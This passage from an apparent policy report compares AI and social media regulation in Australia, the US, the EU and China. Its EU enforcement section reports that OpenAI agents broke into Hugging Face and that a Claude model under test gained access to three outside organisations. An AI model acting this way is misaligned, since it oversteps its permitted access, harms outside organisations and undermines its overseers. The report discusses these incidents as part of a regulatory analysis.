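The government responded in June 2026 by announcing that it would double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million, AdNews reported in *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). By October the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026). Meta reported in December that it had removed more than 1.5 million under-age accounts and improved its methods. Reddit is challenging the law in Australia's highest court, where the government's lawyer defended it as a modest limit on political expression, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*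 (2026).

### The American verdicts of 2026

American plaintiffs found a way around Section 230 by suing over design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling rather than over what users posted. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children.

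The Los Angeles award is tiny for companies of this size, but thousands of similar claims were pending. A jury's verdict about one person cannot settle the scientific dispute over average effects. The companies contested both verdicts, and higher courts could still decide that Section 230 covers such design choices. It is hard to separate the harm done by endless scrolling from the harm done by the posts themselves.

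### Which changes became costly

The software itself remained easy to change, since a company can alter every user's feed overnight. In 2021, shortly before a British code on children's data took full effect, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users under 18, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late at night.

Habits and social networks became much harder to change. The students Bursztyn studied would have liked to leave TikTok together but not alone, and Australian teenagers face the same problem. Each one who stays gives the others a reason to stay, so a weakly enforced age limit may fail even if many teenagers would welcome an effective one. A minimum age of 16 would have been far easier to introduce in 2005, when few children had accounts to lose. Platforms also came to depend on advertising, so any rule that reduces the time people spend online now threatens their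 revenue.

The legal protection became entrenched too. Companies built their businesses on the broad reading of Section 230, and the United States wrote a similar protection into its 2018 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. The Framework had warned about vested interests forming around tariffs, but they also formed around the lack of rules.

Several changes that once looked impossible have happened. In 2025 Congress required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a victim's request. The same year the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, 28 years after *Reno*. Age checks had become cheaper and more reliable in the meantime, so in this respect delay made regulation easier, a possibility the Collingridge dilemma leaves out.

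### Whether anyone in 1996 could have written the right rule

Officials and judges made many predictions about the internet in 1996 and 1997. They forecast its growth more accurately than its effects on people.

| Prediction | Who made or accepted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Online commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by about 2000 | White House | Correct. Online retail sales in the United States alone were about $27 billion in 2000 |
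| The internet will have 200 million users by 1999 | US government, quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court | Correct, and if anything too low |
| Parents will soon have a reasonably effective way to block unsuitable material | Trial court, quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court | Mostly wrong. Filters improved, but children get around them and many do not work inside apps |
| Users seldom come across sexual material by accident | Trial court, quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court | True of the web in 1996, but not of feeds that choose what people see next |
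| Users may gain even more control over the information they receive | U.S. Congress | Mostly wrong on social media, where algorithms choose much of it |
| Industry and new technology can solve most privacy problems | White House | Mostly wrong. Many governments later passed privacy laws |

The mistaken predictions assumed that people would go looking for what they saw online. That was reasonable in 1996, but it meant that nobody was in a position to write a rule about algorithmic feeds. Even ten years later, when millions of teenagers used MySpace, legislators were mainly worried about adults who approached children online. In 2006 the House of Representatives passed the Deleting Online Predators Act, which would have made schools and libraries block minors' access to social networking and chat sites, as the teaching materials in *Internet Law 2006* (2006) record, but the bill never became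 law.

Congress could still have written a better rule without foreseeing any of this. It could have protected services only until someone told them about unlawful material, as it did for copyright in 1998. That would have helped Zeran, though hosts that fear lawsuits tend to remove lawful posts when people complain. Congress could have stated that the protection covered other people's words and not a company's own design decisions, which would have spared the courts decades of argument. It could have required large services to share data with independent researchers, who might then have had evidence about teenagers before most teenagers had accounts.

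A fixed date for reviewing Section 230 would have been the least demanding safeguard, because it required no forecast. It might not have achieved much, because Congress has been free to amend the law at any time since 1996 and has significantly narrowed the protection only once.

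## General-purpose AI in Europe, from Italy's ChatGPT ban to the AI Act

When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Europe had no law written for AI. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator issued an order under data protection law, and OpenAI responded by withdrawing the chatbot from the country for four weeks. The European Union was already negotiating an AI Act, but the first draft dealt with particular uses of AI, so legislators had to add rules for models that people could use for almost anything. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026.

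### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while it investigated the company. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows such temporary limits. The Garante said that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no clear legal basis for training on so much of it. It also said that ChatGPT made false statements about real people, and that OpenAI did not check that users were at least 13, the minimum age in its own terms.

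OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order, and the service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published an explanation of how it used personal data in training and given Europeans a form for objecting to that use. People could ask OpenAI to delete false statements about them, though the company said it could not yet correct such statements. Users in Italy had to confirm that they were 18 or older, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

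Italy could impose the order quickly and lift it easily because one company ran ChatGPT from its own servers and knew what it had to do to restore the service. But the conditions for lifting the order concerned data and age checks. ChatGPT could do the same things in May as it had in March, so the episode is little evidence of whether a government could restrict a chatbot because of what it might do.

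### The study of Italian software developers

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to study how much people relied on ChatGPT. They collected hourly records of the work that more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries posted on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They then compared the change in Italian output after the ban with the change elsewhere, which should remove the effect of anything that happened across Europe at the same time.

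Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Many users soon found other ways to get access.

The loss of ChatGPT alone does not easily explain a fall of half. The chatbot was four months old, many programmers did not use it, and competing coding assistants still worked in Italy. Some of the fall may reflect time spent looking for a replacement. Two days is also a short period for an estimate, and GitHub activity measures how much programmers post, which is only loosely related to the value of what they post.

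Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), gives more reason for caution. It used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The two papers support the claim that the ban briefly disrupted some people's work, but they are not enough to estimate how much harm a ban does in general.

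### A law drafted around uses

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It modelled the draft on EU product safety law, in which a product's intended purpose determines the rules it must meet. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and required chatbot providers to inform people that they were talking to a machine. It imposed no new requirements on most other AI. This approach was close to the proposal to regulate uses of a technology rather than the technology itself.

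ChatGPT did not fit the draft AI Act because it had no single intended purpose. A recruiter could use it to rank applicants, but OpenAI had not built it for that, and the recruiter could not inspect how it had been trained. EU governments added a short provision on general-purpose AI to their version of the law in December 2022, and the European Parliament added separate duties for the underlying models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough for the models, partly because they feared binding rules would hurt European developers such as France's Mistral. In December, negotiators compromised on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. The Act became law in 2024.

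### Which duties can stop a release

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the duties for all general-purpose models, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the additional duties for models with "systemic risk". The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

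| Duty | Models covered | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | No |
| Publish a summary of the training data | All | No |
| Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law | All | No, though it may limit the training data |
| Notify the Commission | Systemic risk only | No |
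| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Systemic risk only | Not by itself, since there is no pass mark |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk only | Yes, if the company cannot reduce them enough |
| Report serious incidents | Systemic risk only | No |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | Systemic risk only | Not by itself |

Most duties on ordinary general-purpose models therefore require only documents. Developers of models with systemic risk must do substantial work, but the Act does not require them to get permission before release. They decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is too high.

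The Commission can overrule that decision. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises these models, has had three powers, described by Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it ask for the source code.
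3. It can require the company to comply with the law or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

As written, Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission broad power to withdraw a model. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" to require measures against a systemic risk, but it can restrict or withdraw a model if it finds this "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect good evidence before upholding such a drastic step. The power is also much less useful against open-weight models, because downloaded copies would stay in use.

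### The Code of Practice

The Act does not explain how to test a model for systemic risk or how much risk is too much. Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. Developers may show that they comply with the Act by following the code or in another way.

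The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, developers must always examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A developer must decide in advance what level of each risk it would accept. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. After a serious incident, it must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

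Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, and Christoph notes that companies that don't sign the code can expect more requests for information.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Act takes effect in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* compares the old and new dates.

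| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses in the original Act | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, policing and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
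| High-risk AI built into products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring general-purpose models released before August 2025 into line.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards that companies needed, the many countries that had not set up bodies to check high-risk systems, and a heavier compliance burden than legislators expected. The rules for particular uses, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, therefore fell behind, while the model rules added two years later began on time. To regulate uses, officials had to turn general requirements into standards for everything from exam marking to medical devices, even though this approach seems to require less knowledge of the technology. The model rules applied to far fewer companies, most of which accepted a single code.

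The new ban on sexual images can stop the release of a general-purpose system. It covers image generators designed to make such images, as well as any that foreseeably make them and lack adequate safeguards. Legislators could define this harm because "nudification" apps had already spread.

### Training computation as a stand-in for danger

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as a single multiplication. For a language model, the usual estimate is

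operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The table applies the formula to the developers' published figures.

| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Operations |
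|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba, 2024) | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Only Llama 3.1 is above the threshold.

Legislators wanted a sign of danger that they could check before anyone knew what a model could do. Larger training runs had generally produced more capable models, so new dangers would probably appear first in the largest ones. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act also assumes that developers plan their computing in advance and so know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training at this scale then cost tens of millions of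 euros, and a handful of companies developed such models. A university or small start-up could therefore be confident that the heavier duties did not apply to it.

The threshold measures what went into a model, and three developments have loosened its connection with what the model can do.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that pace continued, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ operations to train when the Act came into force in August 2024 would take about 9 × 10²³ by December 2026, less than a tenth of the threshold. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a further-trained version of its DeepSeek-V3 model. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best publicly available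 reasoning model, on tests of mathematics and programming, although training V3 took an estimated one-third of the threshold computation.

Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its R1 model. The resulting model scored 72.6% on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The extra training took a tiny fraction of the 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Qwen2.5-32B originally. The Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data but does not mention the much larger amount used to train the model that generated it.

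Models can also improve by using more computation when they answer. An early version of R1 scored 71.0% on the AIME mathematics exam with one attempt per question. When it made 64 attempts at each question and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7% without any additional training computation.

### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires it to amend the threshold or add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the official text of 27 July 2026.

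The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's size, the quality of its data, the computation used, its performance on benchmarks and its number of users. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk.

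It is unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it. An Nvidia H100 doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about seven million hours for a run of 10²⁵ operations, which costs about $14 million at $2 an hour. As more companies can afford this, the rule will cover models that are no longer near the frontier. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, because a smaller run can now produce abilities that worried legislators in 2023.

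Whether a computation threshold should rise as models improve depends on the danger. If officials fear abilities that nobody has seen yet, they should watch the most advanced models and raise the threshold as those models improve. But a known ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, does not become safer when better models appear, so officials who fear one should test for it directly in models of any size. A computation threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which new models to examine first, but falling below it is poor evidence that a model is safe enough to ignore.

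### Cost to European firms

Many European companies thought the Act would put them further behind American and Chinese rivals. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. A spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed the delay to the high-risk rules.

Most of the evidence about cost comes from forecasts. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, estimated in 2021 that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had worked on the cost study for the Commission, replied that the costs he relied on would fall only on high-risk systems, a small share of all AI, and mainly on firms that did not already meet similar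 standards. Both the estimate and the reply predate the rules on general-purpose models.

The evidence about the GDPR is better. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after that law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. This suggests that a broad law can impose heavy costs on small developers. The comparison fits the AI Act's high-risk rules better than its heaviest model duties, because those duties apply to companies that can pay for enormous training runs. Privacy law also caused one of the clearest delays to an AI product. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after launching it in Britain and the United States, because Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions about it.

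### Vague duties and self-assessment

Companies also complain that they cannot tell what the Act requires. A duty to reduce risks to "society as a whole" could mean almost anything. The usual reply is that precise rules written in 2023 would have been wrong by 2026, and that a code is easier to revise than a law. The code partly supports this, since loss of control was among the risks developers were supposed to examine under it a year before AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had signed the code, so either following it was not enough to prevent the break-in or OpenAI did not follow it properly.

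The vagueness also leaves much to the companies' judgement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results.

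That would take more staff. Before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, about 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

### Enforcement since August 2026

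Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The breach of Hugging Face turned this routine supervision into a test of the law. Anthropic had disclosed a similar incident, in which a Claude model under test gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests,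 according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk reports that by late November the office was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and had not fined either company or restricted a model. Unnamed sources quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) said the Commission might open formal proceedings that month or in January.

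The Commission may not have the power to punish these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc's sources suggest that the companies may still have failed to assess their risks properly. The Act's wording partly supports this argument, because developers of models with systemic risk must reduce risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The Commission's case would be much stronger if the agents ran on models that were already on the market. Otherwise it would have to argue that a duty on released models also covers an unreleased one.

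Critics who call the Act obsolete usually point to the computation threshold, which the Commission can change by itself. The exemption for testing made sense in a law based on product safety, but it does not suit AI agents that can do damage during a test. Removing it would be harder than changing the threshold, because Parliament and the member states' governments would have to approve an amendment. They took about eight months to approve the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that mostly gave companies more time.

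## China's approval of generative AI services before release

China requires a company to submit its own chatbot to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the public, whereas the EU lets developers release a model without asking permission. The CAC tests the chatbot and can keep it offline until its answers are acceptable. It also runs much of the country's online censorship.

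### The 2023 Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. It issued the final version with six other government bodies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the full text in English.

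The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A laboratory can therefore train any model, a bank can use one internally, and a company can sell one to customers abroad without approval under these rules. The Measures do not mention publishing a model's weights.

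Covered services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. They must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC.

The draft was considerably stricter.

| | April 2023 draft | Final version |
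|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Covered | Exempt unless the public gets access |
| Training data | Companies must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to make it more so |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to improve its accuracy |
| After illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop the output, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
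| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,500) | None of their own, though other laws' penalties apply |

No company could have met the draft's accuracy standard, since every chatbot makes mistakes. The law firm Han Kun attributed the changes to public comments and thought the exemption for research greatly reduced the burden on developers. The draft had also required companies to apply for a security assessment before offering a service. The final version left out the word "before", but officials still required companies to apply first.

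### How a filing became a licence

China introduced algorithm filing in March 2022 for systems that recommend content, such as video feeds. Companies had to file within ten working days of launch, so filing was a notification rather than a request for permission. The 2023 Measures refer to the same procedure, but the CAC built a second, much stricter one for generative AI.

Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together how the second procedure worked from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. One of the lawyers explained that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." The local government of Guangzhou has since published a guide to filing, which sets out the main steps:

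1. The company gets a form from the CAC's provincial office.
2. It assesses its own model and writes a security report. It also prepares its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It creates test accounts for officials, some with its moderation filters on and others with them off. Officials can then see what the model produces by itself as well as what the public would see.
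4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, the company changes the model or the documents and resubmits them.
5. The national office reviews both again. It either issues a filing number or makes the company start over.
6. The CAC publishes the names of approved services, and companies display their numbers to users.

An app that uses somebody else's approved model needs only a lighter registration with the local office, without a security report.

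Scholars have disagreed about whether this system is registration or something closer to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who said that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, argued that officials had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's account for companies that offer their own model to the public, while Zhang's account better fits the lighter registration.

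### Test questions and pass rates

A national standard in force since November 2025 explains how to assess a service. It is formally voluntary, but its drafters, who included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, wrote it to support the filing process. Under the standard, a company must write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

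| Type of risk | Number of risks | Fewest questions on each | Fewest in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values, such as subversion and separatism, but also terrorism and pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and health | 7 | 20 | 140 |
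| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, and the company can divide the other 870 questions among the risks as it likes.

Assessors then put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of all 31 risks. In another test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample comes from a bank that includes questions about China's political system and history, so a chatbot has to discuss politics in a way officials accept rather than avoid the subject altogether.

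The standard also bars companies from training on a website or other source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* reports that Chinese analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out".

CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Companies write their own test questions. Officials also run tests, but the CAC has not published the questions they use. The lawyers and other insiders whom Bit Wise interviewed all expected content to be the main concern.

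### Approvals, waiting times and refusals

The CAC had approved 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The figures below for earlier dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Date | Services approved | Apps registered that use an approved model |
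|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first companies waited months for approval. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August. In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months, as GMT8 Press reported in *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If that average counts only completed filings, it excludes companies still seeking approval.

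Apple waited far longer. It launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024, but it needed local partners to offer them in China. Companies building on another firm's model had to choose one filed with the regulator, as shown in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation of the standard's predecessor. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reports that Apple got approval only in July 2026, reportedly with Baidu and Alibaba as partners. *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026) reports that Alibaba's models were cleared by mid-October, but the features had still not reached mainland users. A regulator that can withhold approval without giving reasons can use it as leverage in an unrelated dispute, and the Financial Times reported in June 2025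 that the CAC was holding up Apple's application because of the trade dispute with the United States.

The CAC publishes only approvals, so nobody outside the government knows how many services it has turned down. A company cannot fail outright, since it can always adjust its model and try again, but Bit Wise notes that some may keep doing this for a long time. The Chinese news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, about 45% of which had completed the process. This does not imply a high refusal rate, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

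Officials also police services already online. In July 2023, just before the Measures took effect, an app store removed nearly 100 apps offering access to ChatGPT, telling developers they lacked the necessary permits, according to Han Kun. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke its rules, the law firm Merits & Tree reports. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the two official lists. Some of these products may have been approved and then broken other rules, but the figure suggests that many reached the public without approval.

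### Severe misuse and loss of control

The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to long-term risks. It advised caution about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and mentioned the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass rate for any of these dangers. The 2025 standard does not name them in its requirements or its list of risks.

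Some dangerous answers would still count as failures. Instructions for a bomb, for example, might fall under the promotion of terrorism or the standard's catch-all heading for illegal content. A pass rate of 90% may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but it is a poor safeguard against rare, disastrous answers, because a model that helped one would-be poisoner in ten would be extremely dangerous.

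Other Chinese documents address these dangers more fully. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a broader document from the committee that wrote the 2024 document, came out in September 2025 and covers loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, proposed thresholds at which developers should stop or add safeguards. Both are voluntary, and neither makes approval depend on passing a test for these dangers.

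Binding law has moved more slowly. According to Merits & Tree, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added provisions on AI safety and development. In July, the state planning agency said it was speeding up work on a general AI law. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) describes rules that the CAC and four other departments have issued for chatbots that imitate human companions. These rules extend regulation beyond political content to a different kind of harm.

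The CAC could add tests for weapons or cyberattacks fairly easily, because it already has access to models before launch and the power to delay their release. Even then, the Measures would not cover an incident during testing, like the breach of Hugging Face, because they exempt development. They also give officials no clear power to stop a company from publishing a model's weights.

### The effect on Chinese AI development

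Chinese companies built the leading open-weight models while this system was in force. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, considered that DeepSeek's R1 put Chinese models at the global frontier in early 2025. A Chinese official said people had downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times by July 2026, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*.

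This record refutes the strongest prediction, that a country that requires approval before release cannot produce excellent models. Some people also read it as proof that such approval need not stop progress, but downloads and company registrations are crude measures of progress, and nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the rules.

The exemptions are probably the main reason the rules did so little visible damage. Researchers can train a model, compare it with rivals and publish it for foreigners to download before the CAC approves it. The Chinese record therefore provides very little evidence about what would happen if a government required approval before training or before the release of weights.

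Updates may also avoid most of the delay. Under the standard, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded 133 new approvals but only one change to an existing approval. Chinese companies must have updated far more than one model in those two months, so either most updates need no new approval or companies file them as new services.

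Uneven enforcement is another plausible explanation, and the 14,000 products in the 2026 campaign support it. Uneven enforcement helps small firms with unapproved apps more than well-known developers, whose chatbots are too prominent to go unnoticed.

The effect of state support is harder to assess. Shanghai, for example, offers companies subsidies for renting computing power, using other firms' models and buying training data, under a notice from 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), the city's economic commission. These subsidies can offset the cost of compliance, but other governments subsidise AI too. The rules also protect Chinese companies, because the CAC can have non-compliant foreign services blocked, and Ernie Bot never had to compete freely with ChatGPT for Chinese users.

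The rules probably burden consumers more than researchers. Consumers waited for Ernie Bot and are still waiting for Apple's features. Bit Wise suggests that the rules may also lead companies to sell to businesses or launch abroad first, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Free expression and the wider censorship system

In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked chatbots from several countries 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model and Ernie Bot refused to answer about a third of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. Misleading answers are harder to notice than refusals. A student who gets a fluent but misleading account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests may not realise that anything is missing.

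The rules affect what people ask as well as what they read. Companies must screen what users type, and the standard requires them to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. If a company finds someone using its chatbot for illegal activity, it must keep the records and report the activity to the authorities. Because political dissent can be a crime in China, these rules give people good reason to avoid asking political questions.

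Chinese models with public weights keep some of their censorship when used abroad, but users can remove it by retraining them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Because users can retrain a model in this way, the CAC's tests offer little protection once the weights are public.

A country without political censorship could copy much of the procedure. Officials could get test accounts before launch, run the model with and without its filters, and demand changes before approving it. They could test whether the model gives help with pathogens or cyberattacks, rather than whether it follows core socialist values, and they could publish their standard and let companies appeal. Medicines regulators already work roughly this way. But a chatbot's output is closer to speech than a pill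 is, so courts in a country such as the United States would probably demand narrow tests and strong reasons for them.

China's enforcement would be harder for a democracy to copy. China can exclude unapproved foreign chatbots because it had spent two decades building the means to block foreign websites, and its internet companies were already used to screening content for the state. A democracy could fine companies that have offices or customers in the country and order app stores to remove their products. These powers would be enough to control most large commercial services, as OpenAI's quick withdrawal from Italy suggests. They would not stop a determined user from reaching a foreign website or running a downloaded model. Even China's much more intrusive system does not reliably stop people from running downloaded models.

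## The United States and frontier AI models, 2024 to 2026

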